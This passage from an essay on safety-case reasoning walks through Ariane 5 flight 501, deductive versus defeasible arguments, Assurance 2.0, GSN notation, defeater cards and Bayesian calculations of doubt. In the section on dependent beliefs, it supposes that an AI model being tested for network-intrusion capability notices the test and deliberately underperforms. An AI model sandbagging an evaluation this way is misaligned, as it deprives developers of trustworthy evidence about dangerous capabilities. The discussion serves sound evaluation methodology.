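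Changing one condition at a time also misses combinations. The relay might tolerate heat and damp separately but corrode in air that is both hot and damp. With 20 conditions there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so nobody will check them all. The engineer can at least try the pairs that might affect the same part.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight. About 37 seconds after the main engine received the command to ignite, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures how the rocket is moving and which way it is pointing. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one in reserve, which ran nearly the same software as those on the older Ariane 4.

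Part of this software aligned the unit before launch. It had no use after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This feature came from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds. Operators had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

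The alignment software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit format to a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. On this flight the horizontal bias exceeded that limit, and the conversion caused an error. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The reserve unit shut down first, and the active one did so a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

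Suppose a reviewer had applied the procedure before the launch. The claim would have been that the inertial reference system would guide Ariane 5 correctly throughout its flights, with no more than some stated chance of losing the rocket. The evidence would have included nearly the same software having flown on Ariane 4 without this failure. The gap between this evidence and the claim is the change of rocket. The warrant would have been a general rule, since the Board presumes that people on the project thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4 unless they had to. The rule is sensible because changes introduce errors, but it has an obvious exception when the new rocket gives the software inputs that the old one never did.

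The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk of exceeding their format. They protected only four of them, to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

So the belief that the horizontal bias would stay in range did come up, and it was true for Ariane 4, where the bias cannot reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If someone had asked whether the Ariane 4 flights still counted as evidence with that one condition changed, the answer would have been no. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to examine the three unprotected variables. The project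 partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the unit.

The program protected four variables and left three unprotected, but the Board found no reference to a justification for this directly in the source code. The partners had agreed on the assumption at several contractual levels, but the project had so much documentation that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The unit's specification also didn't list the restrictions on its use that followed from how it was built. The Board thought such a list would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

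Tests could have exposed it too. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against environmental conditions, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have done this on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable moved it. The project also simulated complete flights and had originally planned to include the real units. In 1992 it decided to use software models of them instead, partly because it considered the units fully qualified by their own tests, even though those tests did not include the trajectory.

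Anyone who supposed the claim was false would also have had reason to doubt the reserve unit. If both units are healthy at launch and both fail in flight, an obvious explanation is a fault in the software they share. But the Ariane programme usually planned only for random hardware failures, which seldom affect two units at once. If those are the only failures expected, shutting down a faulty unit and switching to the other is rational.

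We should allow for hindsight, since the Board acknowledges that reviewers dealt with thousands of potential problems and that design errors like this one are not easy to detect. Still, the reviewers had good reason to ask about the trajectory, because the unit's job was to measure motion and everyone knew that the two rockets moved differently.

### When to stop

The Board recommended that the project identify all the implicit assumptions in its flight software about the values it receives from equipment. This is feasible because a program has a limited number of variables. There is no such limit on the beliefs that a whole safety claim depends on, and anyone who tries to write them all down will run into two problems.

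The logician and children's author Lewis Carroll described one of them in 1895. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Carroll has Achilles try to persuade the Tortoise of a conclusion from geometry:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to grant this conditional as a further premise, C. The Tortoise grants it, then points out that he could accept A, B and C without accepting that if they are true, Z must be true. So Achilles adds that second conditional as premise D. Months later, Achilles has written down more than a thousand premises, and the Tortoise still has not accepted Z.

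Achilles mistakenly treats the rule that takes him from premises to conclusion as another premise. Someone who accepts A and B has to draw the conclusion himself, however many premises are added. But the engineer must still state her belief about heat, because her 1,000 results could all be genuine and the relay could stick at 55 °C. "The relay works at 55 °C" therefore adds information about the relay, whereas C adds nothing to A and B, which could not both be true while Z was false. The engineer has nothing more to offer a reviewer who accepts every such statement and still asks why he should accept what follows from them.

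The other problem is that the list of possible exceptions has no end. The computer scientist John McCarthy met this problem while trying to write down common-sense knowledge for computer programs, and called it the qualification problem. *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. We can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to use, and people will still be able to think of more. McCarthy imagines someone who is given a puzzle about crossing a river and proposes a bridge, then a helicopter, then a winged horse. When told the intended solution, this person objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

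McCarthy's answer was to say that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then to assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. He called this "circumscription". We can rely on the assumption in a puzzle, where it holds by convention, but at a real river it is a conjecture that is correct only if we have taken all the relevant facts into account. He did not think probabilities would remove the difficulty, because people usually settle on the normal case before they think of possibilities such as a sea monster, and so never assign them a probability.

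The engineer's argument also ends with a conjecture of this kind, that nothing she has left out would stop the controller from working. Rushby says she may rely on it only if she has considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change her assessment or, as he more realistically puts it, that she cannot imagine any that would. Used alone, this standard would let an engineer with little imagination stop early. But it suggests how to deal with McCarthy's endless list, because most items on it would not change anyone's assessment.

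A workable rule is to state the beliefs that are open to doubt and could change the conclusion. A belief is open to doubt if an informed reader, not just the author, could reasonably question it. It could change the conclusion if the author would drop the claim on learning that the belief was false. Working out how much a doubt weakens the evidence requires calculation, but a rough yes or no is enough to decide which beliefs to state.

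By this rule, she should state that the relay works at 55 °C. She can leave out the belief that steel keeps its strength at 55 °C because, although it matters a great deal, no informed person doubts it. She can also leave out the belief that the rig sent exactly 1,000 signals, since it may have sent 998 and this would make no difference. Engineers have several notations for recording the beliefs that should be stated.

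### What the stopping rule misses

The rule cannot help with a belief that nobody has thought of. It can also fail when people have thought of a belief and are wrongly sure of it. The Ariane engineers had considered whether the horizontal bias would stay in range and concluded that it would. If they had followed the rule using only their own sense of what was doubtful, they would have left that belief out and still lost the rocket.

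The Board's recommendations partly address this. The Board asked for reviewers from outside the project to consider the substance of the arguments, not just check that the verifications had been done. It also wanted the documents that justify the code to receive as much attention as the code. It seems wise to go further and treat any belief carried over from an earlier use of a system as open to doubt until someone has checked it for the new use. This would have put the horizontal bias on the list however confident the engineers were.

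Two beliefs can also make each other look unimportant. An engineer who trusted the reserve unit might have thought that an error in the active unit would do little harm, and one who trusted the software might have thought the same about a weakness in the reserve unit. Neither belief would then seem able to change the conclusion, and the rule would leave out both. To catch this, the reviewer has to ask what would happen if both were false. This matters most when one belief is the reason for not worrying about the other.

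The list of beliefs applies only to the claim it was written for. If the factory moves the controller to another boiler, updates its software or keeps it for a sixth year, beliefs that were too obvious to mention may become doubtful. The engineer then has to write a new claim and check it against the evidence again, even if the controller has worked perfectly so far.

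## Writing the beliefs into the argument as premises or as exceptions

An engineer who has found the beliefs her argument depends on can write them into it in two ways. She can add them as premises until the conclusion follows deductively, so that anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. Or she can leave the argument defeasible and list the exceptions, which are the conditions under which it would no longer support the conclusion. Both methods state the beliefs, but reviewers will tend to ask different questions about them.

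### One test record in three forms

Suppose a water company wants to install a controller that stops a pump when a storage tank is full. An engineer fills a test tank 400 times and writes:

"The controller stopped the pump in all 400 tests, so it will stop the pump whenever the tank at Mill Road fills this year."

A reader will probably ask whether the test log is accurate and whether 400 tests are enough. The engineer also believes that conditions at Mill Road will be like those in her tests, but nothing in her sentence would prompt anyone to question that.

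She could turn the sentence into a deduction:

1. The controller stopped the pump in all 400 tests.
2. Whenever the tank at Mill Road fills this year, it will fill under conditions that the tests covered.
3. A controller that stopped the pump in all 400 tests will stop it whenever a tank fills under conditions that the tests covered.
4. Therefore, the controller will stop the pump whenever the tank at Mill Road fills this year.

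The hidden belief is now premise 2. Anyone who knows Mill Road can object that storms there often interrupt the electricity, while the test site had steady power. Premise 3 is also too strong. A controller that fails once in 1,000 fillings has about a two in three chance of passing 400 tests, so passing them can't show that a controller never fails. The engineer should claim less, for instance that the controller will fail less than once in 100 fillings. A controller worse than that would have at most about a 2% chance of passing.

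Or she could leave the argument defeasible and list what would defeat it:

The controller stopped the pump in all 400 tests, so presumably it will stop the pump whenever the tank at Mill Road fills this year, unless

- the log is wrong about whether the pump stopped (eliminated: a separate flow meter agrees with the log);
- the controller at Mill Road has different software (eliminated: the version numbers match);
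- a power cut can make the controller miss the signal that the tank is full (open: the test site had steady power);
- this model has let tanks overflow elsewhere (eliminated: the company asked 30 other users, and none reported an overflow).

From this version she can see that the next step is to cut the power during a test. Premise 2 covers the same problem, but so broadly that someone could doubt it without having a particular test in mind. The list, however, can leave out a problem. If weed clogs the water-level switch at Mill Road every summer, premise 2 is false, but every line of the list may still be correct.

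### Rushby's case for deduction

The computer scientist John Rushby is a leading advocate of the deductive form. In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (2013), he distinguishes logic doubt, which is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, from epistemic doubt, which is about whether the premises record accurate and complete knowledge of the system. If every step is deductive, software can check the logic, and human reviewers can concentrate on what people know about the system.

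Reviewers could use the help, since the safety case for a real system typically runs to thousands of pages. Rushby cites a study in which Greenwell and colleagues found logical fallacies in all three of the industrial safety cases they examined. Two reviewers read each case and differed considerably in the flaws they found.

Rushby also translated a small example of a safety argument into a formal language, and immediately found a gap. The argument included a claim that three hazards were under control, and estimates of how often two of them would occur. It also included a report that the software of two protection systems met certain development standards, but nothing connected this to the hazards. Rushby supplied a likely connection: the estimates assumed that the software seldom fails, and the standards were the reason for assuming it. A reader of the original might easily have filled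 this in without noticing that it was missing.

Evidence rarely proves anything deductively, so *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) divides a safety case into evidential steps and reasoning steps. An evidential step goes from evidence to a modest claim, such as from test results to "The software is adequately tested". People judge whether the evidence is strong enough and, if it is, treat the claim as a premise in the deductive argument. A reasoning step goes from claims to a further claim and must be deductive. Since the premises are only plausible, so is the conclusion.

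Evidence always has some weaknesses, but Rushby thinks some matter much more than others. Tests, for example, cover only a sample of the situations a controller will meet. He calls this weakness "graduated" because engineers can reduce it by degrees, with more tests or another kind of evidence. But if the engineer tested different software from that at Mill Road, her results have no value as evidence, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Rushby calls a fault like this "noetic". He asks engineers to manage graduated weaknesses and eliminate noetic ones.

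Rushby requires the reasoning steps to be deductive because of the indefeasibility criterion, a standard he takes from the theory of knowledge. By the same test, engineers can stop looking for exceptions when they can't imagine any new information that would change their assessment. If the claims at one step strongly suggest the next claim but do not imply it, the engineers have not dealt with whatever could make the next claim false. Rushby writes in *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases* that defeasible cases have "gaps of unknown size".

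The criterion should rule out only those defeaters that nothing else defeats. In a standard philosophical example, we see Tom Grabit steal a book from the library. Unknown to us, his mother says that Tom is away and that his identical twin is in the library. Her statement would undermine our belief if we heard it. But she has dementia, Tom has no twin, and he did steal the book, so it would be unreasonable to reject our belief because of what she said. Similarly, a safety case can be open to serious objections, as long as its authors have a good answer to each one.

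### The case for listing exceptions

Other authors doubt that safety arguments can be deductive. In *Toulmin’s Warrants*, Toulmin's rule about men born in Bermuda holds only "generally". Dropping that word makes the argument valid but the premise false. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, add that people usually write safety cases in ordinary language. They argue that nobody can say in general that the conclusion follows unless someone can formalise the claims and prove that some imply others.

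Rushby, drawing on Hempel's work, reports that McCarthy's problem of the endless list also arises in science. The change in a metal bar's length is proportional to the change in its temperature, unless something rigid encases part of the bar or someone is hammering one end flat. If physicists can't state the law of thermal expansion without leaving room for exceptions, an engineer is unlikely to be able to state a claim about a pump without them.

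Eliminative argumentation, developed by Goodenough and colleagues, makes the exceptions the main part of the argument. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 to establish a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons it might be false. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". An engineer lists the reasons to doubt her claim and grows more confident as evidence eliminates them, so the evidence supports the claim only indirectly.

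This describes some kinds of evidence well. Matching version numbers matter at Mill Road because they remove a reason to disregard the 400 tests, though on their own they are not a reason to think that a pump controller works. Engineers have also used the approach on large systems. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports of success, including one on the protection system for CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

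However, a short list of doubts is easier to clear than a long one. An engineer who thinks of two doubts and removes both doesn't deserve more confidence than one who thinks of twenty and removes nineteen, unless the remaining doubt is serious. So an engineer's confidence should depend on how hard she looked for doubts as well as how many she removed.

### Whether the list is complete

Rushby "emphatically" rejects the view that safety arguments are too complex and uncertain to be deductive. He says that the purpose of a safety case is to manage complexity and uncertainty, and that his approach confines the uncertainty to the evidential steps. Tests can't prove software correct, but this is no objection to his approach, because it doesn't require anyone to deduce correctness from tests.

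Some reasoning steps are clearly deductive, or nearly so. Suppose a system has to respond within 10 milliseconds, and its three parts run one after another and take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. The system will respond in time, provided that the connections between the parts add no more than 1 millisecond. Other steps look similar but fail, such as concluding that an aeroplane is safe because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. The aeroplane may still be unsafe because of how the parts work together.

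The difficult steps are those where nobody can be sure of having listed everything. An engineer might use three premises to argue that a system is safe: it is safe if she has dealt with all its hazards, these are all its hazards, and she has dealt with each of them. The logic is valid, but she may have overlooked a hazard. Rushby treats "These are all the hazards" as a claim that needs evidence, such as how the engineers searched for hazards, how diligent they were, and how well their method has worked before. He deals with Hempel's problem in the same way, by having the engineer state the conditions her conclusion needs, claim that they are sufficient, and support that claim.

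A critic could reply that this only moves the doubt elsewhere. Rushby insists that it is not a trick, because authors who use defeasible steps never have to show how large the gaps are. He admits that we can't be certain of having found every condition, but he wants authors to say "this is where we make our stand". This seems partly right. If the engineer has overlooked the weed, her deduction fails just as her list of exceptions does. But a reviewer can ask for evidence for premise 2, whereas an incomplete list may not prompt anyone to ask what is missing. An author who lists exceptions can also add "and these are all the serious exceptions", though, and then the two approaches differ very little.

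The indefeasibility criterion might also encourage reviewers to raise endless far-fetched doubts, and authors to fill the safety case with answers to them. Rushby thinks it will discourage both. If the authors have recorded their answers to every credible objection, they can quickly dismiss an objection that repeats an earlier one or fails for a reason they have already given. This is plausible when a safety case is nearly complete, but early on nobody has written the answers. Rushby recommends tolerating gaps at that stage and making the steps deductive only at the end.

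Rushby also acknowledges that his approach requires engineers to know and list the possibilities. They can do this for a commercial aircraft, partly because they choose conservative designs to keep its behaviour predictable. Listing them is much harder for a self-driving car on a busy motorway, or for machine-learned software, which engineers can't inspect in the usual way. Rushby hopes to keep the approach for such systems by gathering some of the evidence, and completing the argument, while they are in operation. Someone who favours listing exceptions could fairly say that the list should stay open in these cases.

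### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby combined the two approaches in a method they call Assurance 2.0. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), recommends making arguments mostly deductive, using other steps only where absolutely necessary, and recording the defeaters that have been answered. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby later worked out in detail how defeaters should affect the rest of the argument.

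Engineers using the method draw their argument as a diagram. Anyone who doubts part of it attaches a red oval to that part and writes the doubt inside, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The software then treats the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe. Somebody then has to investigate. If the doubt is justified, the engineers change the argument and perhaps the system. If it is not, they record why, and can keep the exchange as a comment for later readers with the same worry. They can also accept the doubt as a residual doubt if they can justify judging the risk tolerable.

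Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with an electrician who has installed a light. He argues that the light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and claims that there is nothing else to consider. A reviewer doubts this and raises the exception that each part might work now and fail soon afterwards. They investigate and find good evidence that the bulb will last, but none yet about the switch or the wiring. They also realise that "OK" was too vague, so they change the main claim to say that the light works now and will probably keep working for a stated time, and revise the rest of the argument to match.

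Bloomfield and colleagues treat a claim as unsupported, not false, when one of the claims beneath it is false. This avoids the mistake that logicians call denying the antecedent. Suppose the power at Mill Road fails while the tank is filling. Premise 2 is then false, but the tank won't necessarily overflow, since the controller may cope with power cuts.

Engineers who prefer eliminative argumentation can use it within the same diagram. They attach the exact opposite of a claim, such as "The light is faulty", and try to refute every reason it might be true. Either way, the finished argument should contain no unanswered doubts except residual ones. In effect, engineers work with exceptions while writing and reviewing the argument, and finish with premises. Because a residual doubt may concern a step that isn't deductive, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the result as close to a logical proof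 but not equivalent to one.

They report disagreement about whether the people who approve a system should see the answered doubts. Their colleague Shankar says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". But someone deciding whether to approve the controller at Mill Road may well wonder about power cuts, and would save time by reading how the engineer dealt with them. The software lets authors show or hide the answered doubts.

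An argument may also need reopening after approval. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI systems, where people may discover new threats or vulnerabilities once a system is in use. It recommends that developers have a way to identify new defeaters quickly and investigate the most significant ones first.

### Where the beliefs go in a diagram

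Two notations for safety cases are in common use. In Claims Arguments Evidence, the notation of Assurance 2.0, an engineer draws a claim above the claims or evidence that support it. Between them she puts an argument node, in which she explains why the support is sufficient. If the step depends on a further belief, she draws it to the side as a side-claim. In Assurance 2.0 the reasoning steps then have this form:

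(side-claim ∧ supporting claims) → main claim

This means that if the side-claim and all the supporting claims are true, the main claim is true. In the pump argument, premise 2 would be a side-claim. The engineer has to support a side-claim like any other claim, or mark it as an assumption and justify doing so.

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are called "goals" and references to evidence are called "solutions". The engineer could make premise 2 a goal and support it with evidence, but GSN also has three other places for background information. The definitions below follow Astah's *Model Elements in GSN* and Adelard's guidance. Both companies make software for drawing safety cases.

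| Element | Purpose | Example from Mill Road |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Defines terms or describes the setting | "Mill Road" means the pumping station and its one tank |
| Justification | Gives the reason for arguing in a certain way | The company's rules require tests with a full-sized tank |
| Assumption | States something that the authors deliberately leave unsupported | The power will not fail while the tank is filling |

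According to Adelard, an assumption can indicate uncertainty or show that another party is responsible for the matter. For example, the electricity supplier might have promised the water company a backup line. But if nobody else is responsible, an engineer should write "The power will not fail" as a goal, because writing it as an assumption would leave her weakest belief undefended.

Graydon argues in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that definitions of context allow several interpretations, and that readers who interpret it differently may be more confident in a system's safety than they should be. Suppose the engineer writes "Mill Road, with steady power" as context. One reader might think she is asserting that the power is steady, while another might think she is limiting her claim to times when it is, so that the claim doesn't cover storms.

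GSN users may also not explain why their supporting claims are sufficient. GSN has a "strategy" element, but Rushby points out that they use it to describe how they are arguing, for instance hazard by hazard, and often omit it. The reader then has to assume the step is obvious. With Claims Arguments Evidence, as Rushby interprets it, the engineer has to explain each step.

GSN arguments can also include exceptions, using an extension for challenges in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In the formal description of the notation by the German research institute fortiss, a defeater can challenge any element, including an assumption, a justification or an item of context. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, experts judge how far a successful challenge affects the rest of a GSN argument, whereas Assurance 2.0 has fixed rules for this.

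A better notation may not make much difference if people write the safety case badly. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists weaknesses of current practice, including confirmation bias and that engineers often write the safety case after finishing the system and treat it as paperwork. He expects improving the process to help more than new notations and tools. At Mill Road, for instance, thinking of power cuts before the tests would have helped more than drawing them correctly in the argument afterwards.

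### A separate argument about confidence

If an engineer puts every belief into the main argument, readers may lose track of how the system prevents harm. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose writing a safety argument about the system and its risks, and a separate confidence argument that gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument's structure and the material it relies on. They say authors have traditionally mixed the two, and that separating them makes each clearer and helps avoid unnecessary arguments and evidence.

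The engineer connects the safety argument to the confidence argument by marking where the reader of the safety argument needs a reason for confidence. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* gives the example of a safety argument about how engineers have dealt with all the hazards. A confidence argument attached there should give their reasons for believing they have identified every hazard. Rushby would instead make that belief a premise of the main argument. For the pump, the safety argument would be that the controller detects a full tank and stops the pump. The confidence argument would cover the accuracy of the log, the version numbers and how well the tests represent Mill Road.

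Separating the safety argument from the confidence argument helps a reader who first wants to understand the design. But a busy reader may stop after the safety argument and miss premise 2, and the tank's safety depends on that premise as much as on the controller's wiring. Someone approving a system should therefore treat an unfinished confidence argument as a gap in the safety case, even if the safety argument looks complete.

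### Defeater Cards

A short entry in a diagram often leaves out why someone raised a doubt and what they were assuming. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording each doubt, or defeater. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 requirements for good records, and arranged the form around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. The "why" section records the reason for raising or dismissing the doubt, the assumptions behind it, and how serious the doubt is. The "how" section records what people have done about the doubt and what risk remains.

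The main example is a small drone flying beyond its pilot's sight. Its safety case includes the claim that the drone reliably detects nearby hazards in the air. The drone combines radio signals from other aircraft with radar and cameras, and the people who wrote the safety case had presumed that using several sensors makes detection more reliable. But when the sensors disagree, the drone can alternate between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card's rationale is that combining badly calibrated sensors can make their shared errors worse. The underlying assumption is that sensor noise follows the same pattern in every environment. According to the card, the problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions.

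A reviewer can do more with this than with "unless the sensors disagree". She might ask for measurements of sensor noise in fog. She can also see that the proposed remedy, keeping the camera from pointing too close to the sun, doesn't address disagreement caused by radar clutter. The card is still marked "open", and it states that the drone may miss some aircraft.

The example also shows that the form is unclear about whose assumptions it records. Gohar and colleagues define the underlying assumptions as those someone uses to interpret the evidence and to judge whether the doubt is plausible. But the assumption about sensor noise seems to belong to the original safety argument, and the doubt arises because that assumption may be false. Separate spaces for the original argument's assumptions and those of the person raising the doubt would be clearer, since a reviewer needs to question both.

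Cards take time to fill in, and Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested how engineers use them. They tried the form on two systems and published twelve more cards as examples. They found that many defeaters in the literature were little more than "Unless it doesn't work", and that the card's questions encouraged people to explain how something might fail. They also warn of "defeater hacking", which means omitting or misclassifying serious doubts, or recording many trivial ones, to make a safety case look stronger than it is. An engineer at Mill Road could complete excellent cards for the log and the version numbers but never write one for the power cuts.

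## Calculating how doubt about a belief weakens the evidence

The engineer at Mill Road knows that her 400 pump tests are weaker evidence if a power cut can confuse the controller. She can state this doubt in her argument without knowing how much weaker they are. If she thinks it 80% probable that the controller can cope with power cuts, the tests keep some of their force, and she can use probability theory to calculate how much.

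The calculation is easiest to follow for a test with two outcomes. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new AI model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's computer network. The developer asks it to break into a practice network, and the model passes the test if it does not get in. A pass is reassuring only if a model with the capability would show it in the test. A capable model might also pass because it lacked the right tools or held back.

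### The formula

Let C be the statement that the model has the capability, E the statement that it passes the test, and B the belief that the test brings out the capability in a model that has it. B stood for all the background beliefs in the earlier formulas, but here it stands only for this doubtful one, and we take the rest for granted.

According to the law of total probability, we can find the probability of an event by averaging its probabilities in the different possible cases, giving each case a weight equal to its own probability. Here B is either true or false, so for a model with the capability:

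P(E | C) = P(E | C and B) × P(B | C) + P(E | C and not B) × P(not B | C)

The left-hand side is the probability that a capable model passes. On the right, P(E | C and B) is the probability that it passes a test that works, and P(E | C and not B) is the probability that it passes one that doesn't. The weights P(B | C) and P(not B | C) are the probabilities that the test works and that it doesn't, given a capable model. We assume for now that B and C are independent, so learning whether the model has the capability would not change how likely we think the test is to work. Then P(B | C) equals P(B).

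Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a model has the capability even though it passed:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

The numerator is the probability that the model has the capability and passes, and the denominator is the probability that it passes whether or not it has the capability.

Suppose the developer starts with a 30% probability that the model has the capability. A model without it always passes. A model with it passes 5% of the time if the test works, and always if the test doesn't work. If the developer is 80% confident in the test, then:

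P(E | C) = 0.05 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.24

P(C | E) = 0.24 × 0.3 / (0.24 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.072 / 0.772 ≈ 9.3%

If the developer were certain that the test works, the remaining probability of danger would be 2.1%, so a 20% doubt about the test makes it more than four times as high. At 50% confidence, the probability would be 18.4%.

We can check this by counting. Imagine 1,000 developers in this position, each with a different model and a different test:

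| | Test works | Test doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the capability | 240 models, 12 pass | 60 models, 60 pass |
| Model lacks the capability | 560 models, 560 pass | 140 models, 140 pass |

In total, 772 models pass, and 72 of them (9.3%) have the capability. Most of those 72 passed because their test didn't work.

### More passes or a better test

The developer might repeat the test to reduce the 9.3%. Suppose a capable model has an independent 5% chance of passing each run if the test works, but passes every run if it doesn't. On average, fewer than one of the 12 capable models in the top left of the table would pass a second run, but all 60 beside them would. The probability that the model has the capability would fall only to 8.0%. More runs would bring it closer to 60 out of 760, or 7.9%, but never below that.

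| Confidence that the test works | Probability of the capability after one pass | After unlimited passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 95% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 9.3% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 18.4% | 17.6% |

If the developer instead finds reason to be 95% confident in the test, a single pass brings the probability down to 4.0%. The developer could look for such a reason by trying the test on another model that is known to be able to break into networks. More tests of the boiler controller in the cool workshop would have been a waste of time for the same reason, but here we can calculate how much is wasted.

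A pass should also make the developer a little more doubtful that the test works. Of the 772 passes in the table of 1,000 models, 200 come from tests that don't work, so a pass raises the probability that the test doesn't work from 20% to 25.9%. The probability rises because a test that doesn't work passes every model, including the capable ones, most of which a working test would fail.

The probability of the capability after a pass is 2.1% if the test works and still 30% if it doesn't. Averaging these with the weights that apply after the pass, 74.1% and 25.9%, gives the correct 9.3%. It is an easy mistake to use the weights from before the pass, 80% and 20%, which give 7.7%, lower than even unlimited passes could justify.

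### Which belief to check first

Suppose the 5% figure also depends on staff marking the results carefully, and that with careless marking a capable model would pass a working test 15% of the time. If the developer learned that the marking was careless, the probability that the model has the capability would rise from 9.3% to 12.1%. If the developer learned instead that the test doesn't bring the capability out, the probability would return to 30%. Other things being equal, the developer should first check the belief that would change the result most if it were false, which here is the belief about the test.

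*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends also considering how likely a doubt is to be justified and how much effort it would take to find out. A second person could re-mark the results in an afternoon, so it may be sensible to do that first, even though less depends on the marking.

### When the belief and the capability are not independent

A model that is good at breaking into networks may also be good at noticing that it is being tested, and may deliberately underperform. The test would then work worst on the models the developer most needs to catch. The formula still holds, but we have to use P(B | C), the probability that the test works on a capable model, and can no longer substitute P(B) for it. Suppose the test has an 80% chance of working overall but only a 60% chance if the model is capable. After one pass, the probability that the model has the capability is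 then 15.6%, not 9.3%. If the test instead had a 90% chance of working on a capable model, that probability would be 5.9%. A test's record on ordinary models may therefore be weak evidence about P(B | C).

However strong this dependence is, a pass in this example can't make the capability more probable than it was before the test. A model without the capability always passes, so a pass is never more likely from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. But many safety claims allow for some failures, so a system that meets its target may still occasionally fail a test. For these claims, good results can reduce confidence.

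### Two kinds of evidence for one claim

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies how this can happen, using the example of a claim that a safety system will fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act. Two kinds of evidence support the claim: a long series of tests without a failure, and a formal verification that the software meets its specification. Using both is often recommended, on the theory that if one turns out to be unreliable, the other may not.

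Evidence from testing depends on the belief that the "oracle", which determines whether the system responded correctly to a test, is itself correct. Evidence from verification depends on the belief that the specification is correct. Littlewood and Wright assumed, pessimistically, that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against a faulty specification. They also expected the two faults to be correlated, since someone who doubts the specification will probably doubt the oracle too.

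In one of their examples, 4,602 tests without a failure leave a 12% doubt about the claim, and so does verification alone. Together they leave 4.5%, which is a large improvement but more than the 1.4% expected from treating the two doubts as independent and multiplying them. In another example, the oracle and the specification are each 80% likely to be correct, but the chance that both are wrong is 10%, rather than the 4% it would be if they were independent. Testing alone leaves a 7.4% doubt, and adding verification reduces it only to 6.2%.

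Littlewood and Wright then searched for cases in which tests without failures reduce confidence in the claim. In one, an imaginary expert begins 99.6% confident in the claim, sees 17,921 tests without a failure, and ends up 66.8% confident. Her starting beliefs imply that, if the specification is correct, the system fails about four times in 10,000. That rate is comfortably within the claim, but it means she should have seen about seven failures. A faulty oracle would explain why she saw none, so her probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. She also thinks that a faulty oracle usually comes with a faulty specification, and a faulty specification with a worse system, so she loses confidence in the system too.

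Adding a second kind of evidence can also lower confidence. In another case, testing alone raises the expert's confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and verification alone raises it to 96.6%. With both, she is only 96.7% confident, which is less than with testing alone. She believes that software is almost never perfect, and that imperfect software hardly ever passes verification against a correct specification. So when the software passes, her probability that the specification is faulty rises from 0.04% to 3.7%. If it is faulty, the oracle probably is too, and the tests are much weaker evidence.

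Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens to real experts, and some of the beliefs in these cases look odd, such as being almost certain at the start that the specification is correct. They also prove that tests without a failure can't reduce confidence in the stronger claim that a system never fails, because a perfect system always passes. A pass can't count against the AI model for the same reason. Still, the expert with 17,921 clean tests is not being foolish. If everyone expected a few failures and the tests produced none, someone should give the oracle a few wrong answers to check whether it rejects them.

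### Combining doubts across an argument

A safety case rests on many beliefs, and someone who has a probability for each may want a single probability for the main claim. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) proposed two ways of combining the probabilities, both working up through the argument from the evidence.

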